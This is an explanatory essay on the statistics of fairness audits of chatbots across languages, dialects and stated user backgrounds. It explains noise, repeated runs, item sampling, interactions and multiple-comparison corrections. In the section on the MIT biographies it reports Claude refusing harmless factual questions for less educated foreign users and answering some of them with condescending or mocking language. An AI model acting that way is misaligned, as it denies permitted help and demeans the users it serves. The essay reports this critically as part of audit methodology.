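Random variation also raises an average of absolute values. Suppose an unbiased model assigns a call level 3 or level 4 with equal probability. If the auditor runs each version once, the shift will be 0 half the time, +1 a quarter of the time and −1 a quarter of the time. The average shift is correctly 0, but the average absolute shift is 0.5.

Running each version more times reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If every output were a coin toss, the average absolute shift would be about 0.18 with ten independent outputs per version and about 0.10 with 30. The dispatch audit's outputs probably varied less than coin tosses for most calls, particularly those about violence, but some of its overall shift of 0.13 must be noise.

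Noise could create a false difference between languages if a model's answers were less stable in one of them. It probably doesn't explain the gender result, because the ordinary average also doubled, and noise does not push that average in either direction. The results for race and religion are harder to judge.

An auditor can estimate how much of the average absolute shift is noise by shuffling the labels. In the dispatch audit, both versions of a call used the same opening and closing phrases in each run. The auditor would randomly swap the labels "cue" and "no cue" within these matched runs, recalculate the average, and repeat this thousands of times. The recalculated averages show what to expect if the cue made no difference. The team has published its data, so anyone could do this for each language.

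### Thirty runs of ten wordings

The team set the models' randomness to zero, so a model given the same text twice should nearly always produce the same answer. To vary the text, the researchers put each transcript between one of ten pairs of phrases, such as a greeting and "Okay, that is all." The 30 runs consist of ten wordings used three times each. The researchers attribute the variation between runs to the wordings and not to chance, but their tests for each model and call treat the 30 outputs as independent.

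Suppose, for example, that the cue raises the priority by one level with two of the ten wordings and has no effect with the other eight, so the average shift is 0.2. If the auditor counts each wording once, the kind of test the team used gives a p-value of 0.15. If the auditor adds two copies of each result, making 30 in total, the average shift is still 0.2 but the p-value falls to 0.009.

The same problem reduces the audit's statistical power. Guey and colleagues calculate that 30 runs can reliably detect effects as small as 0.74 standard deviations. With ten independent observations, the minimum would be about 1.3.

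Effect sizes measured in standard deviations are also misleading when outputs barely vary. On the English version, the model ERNIE 4.5 gave the woman who was followed home a priority 0.93 levels higher than the man, an effect of 5.2 standard deviations. DeepSeek's shift on the Mandarin version was larger in levels (1.47), which is the measure a dispatcher would care about, but smaller in standard deviations (2.2) because its answers varied more between wordings.

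*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns psychologists against a similar mistake, treating a model's repeated answers as if they came from different people.

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) contains an extreme case. Six models played an American, a Mexican or a Chilean and rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly they would express various emotions in four situations. Each model answered each prompt 190 times, and the first analysis treated every run as a separate participant. It used the F statistic, which compares the variation linked to a factor with the variation left over. When a factor has two levels, an F of about 4 is typically enough for significance. For OpenAI's model, the difference between emotions that bring people together, such as friendliness, and those that set them apart, such as pride, had an F of 5,753 but explained only 1.2% of the variation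 in the ratings.

F was so large because the model gave nearly the same answers each time. Only 1.8% of the variation was left over, and the calculation divided it by 8,505, a number that grows with the number of runs. F is therefore roughly (1.2 / 1.8) × 8,505, or about 5,700. Ten times as many runs would have made F about ten times as large without increasing the difference between emotions.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues recognised that their runs were repeated measurements and switched to tests based on the rank order of the ratings, but those tests also assume independent observations. Their reason for choosing 190 runs is weak too. They drew pairs of samples from 300 answers to a single prompt and looked for the sample size at which none of 20 comparisons was significant. But two random samples from the same answers will differ significantly about 5% of the time, whatever their size.

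### Test questions are a sample too

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described a related mistake, which he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Psychologists tested many people on a small set of words, and their statistics allowed for differences between people but not between words. Clark argued that words have peculiarities too, so a result might hold only for the words tested.

*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the underlying problem with an example about cat food. An expert compares two recipes by serving 56 meals to the same seven cats. Serving more meals would reveal more about those seven cats but very little about cats in general. In the dispatch audit, the calls are like the cats. The audit has 19,800 outputs but only 15 pairs of calls, five for each kind of cue.

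Even the gender result is uncertain if the five calls are treated as a sample of possible calls. The shift was larger in Mandarin by 0.10, 0.11 and 0.15 for the three less clear-cut calls, shown in the table, and about the same in both languages for the two about violence. The average difference is 0.07, but with so few calls its 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to +0.16 (p ≈ 0.08). The larger shift in all three of those calls is suggestive, but other calls might show a much smaller difference.

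A single call can also determine how biased a model appears. Claude ranks as the second most biased of the 11 models, largely because of the call about a man loitering near a monument. When the call included a cue that the man was Muslim, Claude lowered its priority by 1.67 levels in English and 2.00 in Mandarin. That call accounts for about 85% of Claude's score for religious bias. Without it, Claude's overall average would fall from 0.22 to 0.11. In Mandarin, the call's average priority fell only because of Claude and DeepSeek, while the other nine models raised it slightly on average.

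With enough calls, an auditor can resample whole calls, as with the election questions, or use a mixed-effects model, a regression that treats the calls as a sample. The regression should let both the urgency and the effect of the cue vary from call to call. Barr and colleagues found that leaving out the varying effects can produce very high rates of false positives. Including them is essential here because a Muslim cue raised the priority of one call and lowered that of another. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* also treats test items and prompt wordings as samples, but not models, because researchers usually choose models deliberately.

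Five calls per cue are probably too few for either method. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that such methods become highly unreliable with very few independent groups, such as fewer than five models. It recommends treating results from so few groups as descriptions of only what the researchers tested.

Allowing for differences between questions can overturn published findings. An earlier study reported that 25 models did worse on maths problems when researchers changed the names and numbers, and concluded that the models could not really reason. Its 5,000 problems were 50 variants of each of 100 originals. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that allowed for differences between the originals, and only 8 showed a significant change.

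### The setting changed with the language

The interpreter who produced the Mandarin calls also replaced the locations, street names and institutions with culturally appropriate ones. As with other culturally adapted prompts, the models may have responded to the language or to what they had learned about crime and policing in the new setting. Describing a suspect as Black might also narrow the search more in a city with few Black residents, which could affect the call's priority for reasons other than prejudice.

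Bhattacharyya and colleagues had a similar problem, because their models answered in English as Americans and in Spanish as Mexicans and Chileans. When they repeated the Mexican and Chilean prompts in English, all six models' answers came closer to the pattern in a survey of real people. Only the language had changed, which showed that language had an effect separate from nationality.

A dispatch audit could do the same by testing calls in both English and Mandarin from both an American city and a Chinese one. An American police force would most need the results for Mandarin calls from its own city, but the audit's substitutions removed those calls.

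## People who write to chatbots in a second language or a dialect

A Mandarin speaker in an American city may write to a chatbot in English because it is the language of their job or college. An audit that compares English with Mandarin would count that person as an English user. But the audit's English prompts are usually in fluent, standard English, so the English score describes only people who write that way. The score could overstate how well the chatbot serves someone who is still learning English, or someone who grew up speaking a dialect of English that the chatbot handles badly.

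### Defining the group

An auditor can define second-language and dialect writers by their background, their messages or their variety of English. Background, such as a person's first language, is useful for studying who is harmed, but it groups beginners with people whose English is nearly perfect. Message features, such as misspellings, are more useful to a developer, who can improve how a model handles them. But native speakers also misspell words, so the result would not describe second-language writers in particular.

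Dialects have their own grammar. "This jacket machine washable?" is grammatical in Singapore English, which is many people's first language. An auditor who marked it as an error would mistake fluent speakers for learners.

### The MIT biographies

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology stated the user's background explicitly in a short first-person biography before each multiple-choice question. The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin. One described a neuroscientist from Boston, and another a man from a Russian village who had little schooling and liked fishing.

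The test used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. It covered GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 8B, all from 2024 or earlier. The team presented the work in January 2026, according to MIT News' *Study*. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on the leading models of late 2026.

On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate when a biography described the user as less educated or as a non-native speaker than when there was no biography. On SciQ, Claude's accuracy fell significantly for less educated users, while GPT-4's small losses were not significant.

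One experiment used pairs of biographies that differed only in education, for an American and an Iranian. Claude's accuracy was:

| Biography | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 78.2% |
| American, more education | 94.1% | 76.5% |
| American, less education | 91.7% | 74.1% |
| Iranian, more education | 94.8% | 77.4% |
| Iranian, less education | 69.3% | 66.2% |

On SciQ, having less education cost the American 2.4 points and the Iranian 25.5. The interaction is therefore about −23 points.

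Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe such effects as compounded, but they tested each cell only against the version with no biography and reported no test of the interaction. If the answers are independent, the 95% interval for the interaction runs from about −27 to −19 points, so chance in the choice of questions is not a plausible explanation.

The choice of biographies is a bigger source of doubt. In a second set of biographies, with male and female versions, the interaction between education and being Iranian was only −9 points on SciQ. It was +5 points on TruthfulQA, because less education lowered scores more for the Americans than for the Iranians. Like the calls in the police dispatch audit, the biographies are a small sample.

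### Refusals in one cell of four

Claude refused 3.6% of questions that came without a biography. Across the experiments, its refusal rates with a biography were:

| | More education | Less education |
|---|---|---|
| American | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Foreign | 3.8% | 10.9% |

Nearly all the increase in refusals is among less educated foreigners. An auditor who compared only educated Americans with educated foreigners would have found a difference of half a point, and one who varied education only among Americans would have found slightly fewer refusals for the less educated. Both would have missed the group that received the worst service. The main effects, +3.4 points for less education and +4.2 for being foreign, do not describe any of the four groups well.

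Some refusals withheld harmless facts. Claude would not tell the man from the Russian village which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs on, though it answered other users correctly. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those sent to less educated users and less than 1% of those sent to highly educated users. GPT-4 almost never refused anyone.

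*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested prompts containing social and demographic personas and found fewer unwarranted refusals in newer model families, except for Google's Gemma models.

### What a stated biography can measure

Adding a user's biography to a prompt leaves the question unchanged, so any difference in the answers must come from the added text. This makes it a good test of how a model uses information about a user, which matters more now that chatbots can remember details from earlier conversations. But few people describe their schooling and hobbies before asking a science question, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is unusual and that their biographies are caricatures.

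The main biographies also differ in several ways at once. The educated non-native speaker is an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose biography is written in broken English. She differs from the Boston neuroscientist in country, field and way of writing. Any of these could cause a gap in results between the two, so the study does not isolate the effect of English proficiency.

A user's biography can lower a chatbot's accuracy even when it is unrelated to the question. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six models factual questions with unrelated self-descriptions, such as one from an aspiring shipbroker. On general trivia, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 60.0%, while the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1 changed by less than one percentage point. On biomedical questions, the self-descriptions lowered all six models' accuracy, and Claude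 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 53.2% to 44.1%.

The fairest comparison is between two biographies, because adding any biography can lower a chatbot's score. In the MIT study, Llama 3 scored 88.7% on SciQ without a biography and 67.4% with the highly educated American's. It also lost at least 11 points with each of the other three biographies in that experiment, so the drop to 67.4% is not by itself evidence of a severe bias against educated Americans.

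Claude may have written some of its mocking replies because it mistook the user's biography for a role it was meant to play. One reply began with a stage direction about broken English and then discussed life in "my village". Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which a user's biography had changed whether the answer was correct, and found that models had also adopted the user's identity in only 35 of them. Users would find such replies insulting whatever the cause, but developers would need to know the cause to fix them.

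An auditor who uses biographies should write several for each combination of conditions and vary the set-up. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that small changes to an experiment could alter which personas seemed to get worse results.

### Messages from real second-language writers

A second approach is to collect messages from real people. For *Native Design Bias* (2024), Reusens, Borchert and colleagues gathered more than 12,000 prompts from 124 native and non-native speakers of English, who each worded set tasks in their own way. On tasks with an objectively correct answer, five models were at most about one percentage point more accurate for native writers. GPT-4o did worse for native writers when guessing the star rating of a food review (77% against 84% for non-native writers), often because it guessed a higher rating than the writer intended.

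The team then told the models whether each writer was a native speaker, sometimes falsely. This made a factorial design, with the writing as one factor and the label as the other. On the objective tasks, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy was:

| | Labelled native | Labelled non-native |
|---|---|---|
| Native writers | 88% | 63% |
| Non-native writers | 87% | 63% |

Telling Sonnet that the writer was not a native speaker lowered its accuracy by about 25 points, whoever had written the prompt, while the writing itself made almost no difference. The drop occurred partly because Sonnet then answered some questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed with the label. A test based on stated identity could therefore find a severe disparity that users who never mention their background would not experience.

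However, most of the writers rated their English at C1 or C2, the two highest levels on the European scale. The one-point gap is therefore poor evidence about people with weaker English, who are harder to recruit for a study that requires writing dozens of English prompts.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared the effects of stated identity and dialect in two newer open-weight models. Gemma 3 failed to do the task much more often when a user described himself as Black than when the request was in African American English. It failed about as rarely on standard English requests with no self-description as on those in African American English. The self-description therefore explains most of the difference, although Haq and Saldías attribute it to dialect. The study also used only one sentence to represent each dialect.

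### Altering the text

A third approach is to rewrite the same request at different levels of fluency. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real Chinese requests for writing help and had a language model translate them into English of varying quality. They separately set five features (content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation) at one of four levels each. They gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models.

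A one-level improvement in a feature was associated with answers scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale, so moving from the lowest level to the highest would add 0.12 to 0.42 points for one feature. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points.

Poor English does not explain all of this. The instructions for the lowest level of content required vague or off-topic ideas, and a vague request is likely to get a worse answer however good its English is. Content and mechanics were the two features most strongly linked to quality. The result for mechanics is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that surface mistakes matter less than organisation and word choice. In a further comparison of requests with similar meanings, those with better grammar got slightly worse answers.

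The scoring is also uncertain, because the model judge's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with people's. A model wrote the faulty English, so the mistakes in it may differ from those Chinese speakers make.

Altering prompts lets an auditor control each language feature and cover levels of English that are rare among paid volunteers. Real messages show which features occur and how often. An auditor could first collect a few hundred messages from learners, then alter a larger set of prompts to match them.

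### Amazon's Rufus and the missing "is"

For their 2025 audit of Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke took questions that Amazon had published as suggestions or as examples of what shoppers ask. They used software called Multi-VALUE to rewrite the questions in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singapore English. The software applies grammatical rules from a database that linguists compiled, and it uses each dialect's common features more often than its rare ones.

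Harvey and colleagues chose this tool because language models tend to exaggerate dialects. They also rejected an existing collection of tweets in African American English paired with standard versions. The writers of the standard versions had often removed swear words and made the tone more formal, so a model might have responded differently because of those changes rather than the dialect.

Each question appeared in six varieties, including standard American English, and at four levels of formality. The team typed all 720 prompts into Amazon's app. They marked a reply as unsure if it asked for clarification or said that information was unavailable, and as incorrect if it gave false information or, for a question about a product, failed to point to the relevant text on the product's page. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) measured attitudes rather than whether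 users get what they need, and found that nine of ten models linked African American English with more negative traits when describing a neighbour.

Amazon's chatbot Rufus was significantly more likely to answer incorrectly in African American, Indian and Singapore English than in standard English, and more likely to give unsure replies in Indian and Singapore English. Many of the errors came from questions that left out "is", as African American and Singapore English often do ("This jacket machine washable?"). Rufus got 25 of 36 such questions wrong (69%), typically by searching for other products, compared with 6 of 108 (6%) when the verb was present. Amazon could test a fix for this pattern much more easily than a general improvement in handling dialects.

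The software that converted the prompts into dialects affects how far readers can trust the other results. It made so few changes for Chicano English that many of those prompts were identical to the standard ones, which would shrink any gap in the results. Native speakers had checked its output for the other four dialects but not for Singapore English. It also leaves vocabulary mostly unchanged. Harvey and colleagues therefore say the audit shows bias against text in a dialect, and that only messages from real speakers could show bias against the people who speak it.

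### Typing errors as a second factor

The four levels of formality were the original text, the same text in lower case, the lower-case text without punctuation, and that unpunctuated text with typing errors added. Rufus did worst on prompts that combined a dialect with typing errors. In one reply, it read a misspelling of "OLED TVs" as "Olde TVs" and praised their vintage look.

Typing errors matter to an equity audit if they do more damage in one variety than in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives these shares of wrong answers:

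| | Clean text | With typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 10% | 15% |
| Singapore English | 20% | 40% |
| Gap | 10 points | 25 points |

Typing errors add 5 points in standard English and 20 in Singapore English, an interaction of 15 points. An audit that used only clean text would find a gap of 10 points. If half of each group's messages contained typing errors, users would experience a gap of 17.5 points.

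A possible explanation is that ordinary sentences contain more clues to their meaning than a reader needs. In "is this jakcet washable", a reader can work out "jakcet" from the other words, but a model that relies on "is" to recognise a question may fail when "is" is missing and another word is misspelled. Testing dialect and typing errors separately would not reveal this failure. Second-language English raises the same issue, and Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* that researchers have mostly studied it separately from typing errors.

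The Rufus audit gives only limited evidence of an interaction between dialect and typing errors. Harvey and colleagues report that quality varied significantly across the combinations of dialect and formality, but that could happen even if typing errors lowered quality equally in every dialect. With typing errors present, only Singapore English had significantly more incorrect replies than standard English. Each cell had just 30 prompts. If about 30% of replies were wrong in every cell and the prompts were independent, an interaction like the one in the table would have a margin of error of about 33 percentage points.

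The text with typing errors was also in lower case and lacked punctuation. To measure the effect of the errors alone, an auditor should compare the last level with the one before it, not with the original text. If the interaction proved real, correcting spelling before a message reaches the model might narrow the gap, provided that the corrector did not also change dialect wording in ways that altered the user's meaning.

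## Why overall and separate results disagree, and which to report

An overall test can find significant variation when most of the separate comparisons do not, as happened with typing errors in the Rufus audit. It can also miss a gap that a separate comparison finds. Both results can be right because the two kinds of test check for different things, but the auditor still has to choose which to report as the main finding.

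Sometimes the overall figure misleads because of what it averages. Opposite gaps for ChatGPT and Gemini cancelled out in the Ramadan audit, and absolute averages hid the direction of bias in the police audit. NewsGuard's six other languages looked much like English when pooled, and a large effect in the Norwegian experiment almost disappeared when the coding changed. Publishing the result for every cell exposes these problems. Other conflicts come from the tests themselves and remain even when readers can see every cell.

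### How seven well-served languages can hide a badly served one

Suppose an auditor scores 200 answers in each of eight languages and finds 142 correct answers (71%) in Swahili and 160 (80%) in each of the other seven languages.

If language made no difference, each language would have about 157.75 correct answers and 42.25 wrong ones. The chi-squared test squares the difference between each actual count and the expected one, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. The seven higher-scoring languages together contribute 1.1 and Swahili contributes 7.4, for a total of 8.5.

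The test has 7 degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways in which eight rates can differ from one another. Chance alone would then produce a total of 7 on average, so 8.5 is unremarkable (p = 0.29).

Suppose the auditor had planned to compare Swahili with the other seven languages, because Swahili has less digital text. The gap is 9 percentage points and its standard error is √(0.789 × 0.211 × (1/200 + 1/1,400)) = 0.031, so the gap is 2.9 standard errors and the p-value is about 0.004.

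Squaring that 2.9 gives 8.5 again, because all the variation lies between Swahili and the other languages. But a single comparison has 1 degree of freedom, so its squared value would average only 1 by chance. The overall test also covers every other way the eight languages could have differed, which dilutes the evidence about Swahili.

If 80% and 71% were the true rates, the planned comparison would detect the gap in about 83% of audits and the overall test in about 53%. With twelve more languages at 80%, the planned comparison would detect it slightly more often, in 87% of audits, but the overall test would detect it in fewer than 40%. Covering more languages can therefore make an audit that relies on the overall test more likely to report "no significant difference between languages" when one group of users is badly served.

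### Why the same comparison is weaker after a look at the data

An auditor who decided to test Swahili only after seeing its low score could not validly report a p-value of 0.004. That p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in a language chosen beforehand. Some language will always score lowest, even if the chatbot serves all eight equally, and this auditor would have tested whichever one it was.

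There are eight ways to compare one language with the rest, so the chance that at least one shows a gap this large is up to 8 × 0.0035, or about 3%. That is still below 5%, but it is much weaker evidence than 0.4%.

The auditor might also have grouped the languages by script, region or anything else that looked interesting. Eight languages can be split into two groups in 127 ways. Scheffé's method corrects for any comparison the data might suggest. It uses 7 degrees of freedom for the 8.5, which brings the p-value back to 0.29. The right p-value depends on which comparisons the auditor would have considered, and readers can check that only if the auditor wrote down a plan first.

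### When only the overall test is significant

The opposite conflict also occurs. Suppose four of the eight languages score 82% and the other four score 74%.

| Correct answers | Overall test | Best language against worst | Planned comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven languages at 80%, Swahili at 71% | p = 0.29 | p = 0.04 | Swahili against the rest: p = 0.004 |
| Four languages at 82%, four at 74% | p = 0.04 | p = 0.053 | One group of four against the other: p = 0.0001 |

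In the bottom row, the overall test is significant, but no two languages differ significantly, even before correcting for the 28 possible pairs. The overall test is significant because it combines the evidence from 16 pairs that each have an 8-point gap.

If the four weaker languages were the ones the auditor had expected to do badly, such as those with little digital text, the planned comparison would be very strong evidence. Without a plan, the auditor can say that the chatbot does not serve all eight languages equally, but can't name a pair that differs.

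### Correcting for many comparisons

If an auditor tests eight languages separately at the 5% level and there are no real differences, at least one will look significant about a third of the time. Corrections reduce this risk by demanding smaller p-values. Here are five invented comparisons with English, with the limits that two common methods set:

| Language | p-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini and Hochberg's limit |
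|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.004 | 0.05 / 5 = 0.010 | 0.05 × 1/5 = 0.010 |
| Hindi | 0.015 | 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 | 0.05 × 2/5 = 0.020 |
| Arabic | 0.028 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167 | 0.05 × 3/5 = 0.030 |
| Korean | 0.034 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 | 0.05 × 4/5 = 0.040 |
| Spanish | 0.40 | 0.05 / 1 = 0.050 | 0.05 × 5/5 = 0.050 |

Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and stops at the first one above its limit. Swahili's p-value is below its limit and Hindi's is above, so only the Swahili result is significant. The method keeps the chance of even one false alarm among all the tests (the family-wise error rate) at or below 5%.

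Benjamini and Hochberg's method starts with the largest p-value and works up the table. Spanish fails but Korean passes, so Korean and every language with a smaller p-value count as significant, four in all. This method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results the auditor declares significant.

The choice between Holm's method and Benjamini and Hochberg's should depend on how the results will be used. Someone about to accuse a company of failing Hindi speakers should use Holm's, because one false accusation would be serious. Benjamini and Hochberg's is better for deciding which languages deserve a larger follow-up test, where a false alarm costs some money but a missed language may stay badly served. In *Hidden Multiplicity in Exploratory Multiway ANOVA*, Cramer, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues (2014) give an example with p-values of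 0.0195, 0.0288 and 0.0329. None of the three is significant under Holm's method, but all are under Benjamini and Hochberg's. They advise publishing both sets of results in such cases.

Correcting for multiple tests matters less when effects are large. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's repeated answers to a prompt are more alike than different people's answers. It covered 299 combinations of 23 models and 13 languages, so about 15 would have looked significant by chance if there were no real differences. After Holm's correction, 271 remained significant.

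The auditor must also decide which tests belong to the same family, the set of tests that a correction covers. Hindi's p-value of 0.015 would pass Holm's limit of 0.0167 if it were the smallest in a family of three. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, compared two ways of getting advice from eight models in a dozen languages, and corrected within each family of comparisons instead of across the whole study. That is reasonable when each family answers its own question, but an auditor who chooses the families after seeing the p-values can often make a result pass.

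### The tests nobody counts

A factorial audit contains several tests even if the auditor runs only one analysis. With two factors, such as language and chatbot, it tests two main effects and an interaction. Cramer and colleagues calculate that if there are no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14%. Three factors produce seven tests and a chance of about 30%, and four factors produce fifteen tests and a chance of about 54%. The Ramadan audit ran three tests on each of three scores. If those nine tests had been independent, the chance of at least one false positive would have been 37%.

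Researchers rarely correct for this. Cramer and colleagues checked 819 articles that six leading psychology journals published in 2010. Nearly half used this kind of analysis, and only about 1% of those applied any correction. The simplest remedy is to register the hypotheses in advance. An auditor who commits to testing only the main effect of language and its interaction with the chatbot has two tests to correct for, however many factors the audit contains.

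### Significant in one chatbot but not in another

If one chatbot has a significant language gap and another doesn't, that doesn't show that the two chatbots differ, though readers often conclude that it does. Gelman and Stern (2006) explain why in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*. In a blog post with almost the same title, Gelman imagines one experiment that estimates an effect of 25 and another that estimates 10, each with a standard error of 10. The effect of 25 is clearly significant (p = 0.012) and the effect of 10 is not. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it could easily be chance.

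The problem also arises when the two p-values are far from 5%. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers would call strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which most would ignore. If they came from two identical experiments, the difference between their estimates would be only about 1.1 standard errors from zero.

The election audit could be misread in the same way. Sonnet 4.6's 14-point loss in Spanish was significant and GPT-5.5's 7-point loss was not, but this does not mean that only Sonnet disadvantages Spanish speakers. The two gaps differ by 7 points, and the interval for that difference runs from about −7 to 21, treating the responses as independent, so the data do not show that Sonnet's gap is larger.

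DeepSeek's gap of 23 points is 16 points larger than GPT-5.5's, a difference with a p-value of about 0.02. However, six models make 15 pairs, and an auditor who picked this pair because its difference was large would need to correct for all 15. A single test of whether the six gaps differ at all gives a p-value of roughly 0.07. The audit therefore provides much better evidence that these models do worse in Spanish than it does about which model has the widest gap.

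### Leaving interactions out of the analysis

Some analysts leave interactions between chatbot and language out of a regression. This gives a more precise estimate of the language gap if it is the same for every chatbot, but gives only the average gap if it differs between them.

*Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* (Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich, 2025) examines 27 factorial experiments published in five leading economics journals between 2007 and 2017. The original researchers had left out the interactions in 19 of them. When Muralidharan and colleagues included them, more than half of the results in those 19 studies lost significance.

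The loss of significance doesn't mean more than half of the original findings were wrong, because with baseline coding, adding the interaction changes the estimate from an average effect to a simple effect. In a two-by-two design, a simple effect uses only half the data, so its standard error is √2 times as large. An effect of 2.5 standard errors (p = 0.01) would then be only about 1.8 standard errors (p = 0.08), even if the interaction were zero. Inferring an interaction from the lost significance would repeat the mistake Gelman and Stern describe.

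*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces the argument to 1935. The statistician Jerzy Neyman argued that experimenters usually want simple effects, and that a small factorial experiment can miss an interaction large enough to make the main effects misleading. Frank Yates replied that nobody had claimed simple and main effects were the same, and that only a factorial experiment can reveal an interaction. Walwyn and colleagues conclude that blanket rules are unhelpful because the right analysis depends on which effect the researcher wants to know.

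For an equity audit, Neyman's choice of effect, the language gap within each chatbot, is usually better. A person typically asks one chatbot a question in one language, so that chatbot's gap affects them. The main effect is more useful to someone whose decision covers all the chatbots, such as a regulator considering a rule for the whole industry.

Walwyn and colleagues give a simplified example from a trial of two kinds of text message for smokers. About 41% of the smokers who received neither kind had stopped smoking a month later, compared with 43% of those who received either kind alone and 31% of those who received both. Each kind therefore raised the rate by 2 points on its own but lowered it by 12 points when added to the other. The main effect of each kind is the average of these two changes, −5 points. Neither main effect was significant, but the interaction was. An analysis without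 the interaction would have suggested that the messages made little difference.

The auditor should decide whether to include the interaction before seeing the data, rather than test it and drop it if the result is not significant. Walwyn and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this two-step method raises the rate of false alarms and biases the estimates. The test can also easily miss a real interaction, because an interaction measured as the difference between two gaps has twice the standard error of a main effect in a balanced two-by-two design.

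### One model that changes the result

The choice of models can also determine whether an interaction appears. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked people and six models for the plurals of invented words, such as "sottle". They used 30 words each in English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek. The models included GPT-4, DeepSeek and BERT, a much older model that fills in missing words and does not hold conversations.

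With all six models in the analysis, people were significantly more accurate than models, apparently in every language. BERT got almost nothing right in any language, which pulled the models' results down. Without BERT, people and models did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.77), but there was a strong interaction with language. The other five models did significantly better than people in English (p = 0.008), and the estimates favoured models in Spanish and people in Catalan and Greek. The English result would survive Holm's correction for four languages.

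Removing BERT was sensible, since hardly anyone would use it as a chatbot, but the researchers made that decision after seeing how badly it did. They also published the analysis with BERT included, so readers can judge for themselves. An auditor can show how much each model affects the result by repeating the analysis with each one left out in turn.

The study also shows why a paper's text should reflect its statistical corrections. Pantelidou and colleagues write that the models did significantly worse in Catalan than in all the other languages, but their table gives a corrected p-value of 0.07 for Catalan against Greek. Without the correction, it would have been about 0.015.

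### Must the overall test come first?

Some analysts look at separate comparisons only if the overall test is significant. This simple rule limits cherry-picking. If a chatbot serves every language equally, the overall test gives a false alarm only 5% of the time, and an auditor who stops when the test is not significant cannot search the separate comparisons for a "significant" language. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends a single overall test, within a mixed-effects model, for comparing many AI models. In its example with six models, this approach changed which claims about their ranking were credible.

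The rule gives full protection against false alarms when there are three languages. If all three are equal, the overall test protects against them, and if one differs, only one pair of equal languages can produce a false alarm. With more languages, the protection is weak, as Cramer and colleagues point out for designs with several factors. Suppose a chatbot serves Swahili so badly that the overall test is certain to be significant, but serves the other seven languages equally. Those seven form 21 pairs, and if the auditor tests each pair at the 5% level, about one will look different by chance.

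The rule can also keep an auditor from reporting a good test. In the invented audit, it would have ruled out reporting the planned comparison for Swahili because the overall p-value was 0.29. Holm's method controls false alarms whether or not an overall test comes first, so the case for going straight to planned comparisons is stronger, provided the auditor really did plan them. The overall test is still useful to an auditor who has no particular language in mind.

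### Multilevel estimates for many languages

With dozens of languages, few auditors can justify a separate prediction for each. A multilevel model, of which the mixed-effects regression for the police calls is one kind, estimates all the languages together. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) treats the tested languages as a sample from a larger population, each with its own average. The model estimates how much languages truly vary, and uses that to decide how far to trust each score:

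estimate = overall average + weight × (language's score − overall average)

weight = true variance between languages / (true variance + variance due to chance)

NewsGuard's seven failure rates average 44.8%, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. With 300 independent responses per language, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The true variance is about 7.2² − 2.9² = 43, so each language's own rate gets a weight of 43 / 52, or 0.84, and the average gets the rest. This lowers Russian's failure rate from 55% to about 53% and raises French's from 34% to 36%. The adjustment partly corrects for the luck that helps put a language at the top or bottom of a ranking.

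The estimate depends on how much of the variation the auditor attributes to chance. If responses about the same false claim had a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier calculation, the weight would fall to about 0.38 and the estimate for Russian to 49%.

A multilevel model can also hide a badly served language. In the invented audit, the weight on Swahili's own result is only 0.18, so its estimate rises from 71% to about 77.5%, and its gap from the other languages shrinks from 9 points to less than 2. The model assumes that the true rates follow a bell curve, so when seven languages have identical results, it attributes most of the eighth's difference to chance. If the auditor tested several languages with little digital text and included that trait in the model, Swahili's estimate would move towards the average for those languages instead.

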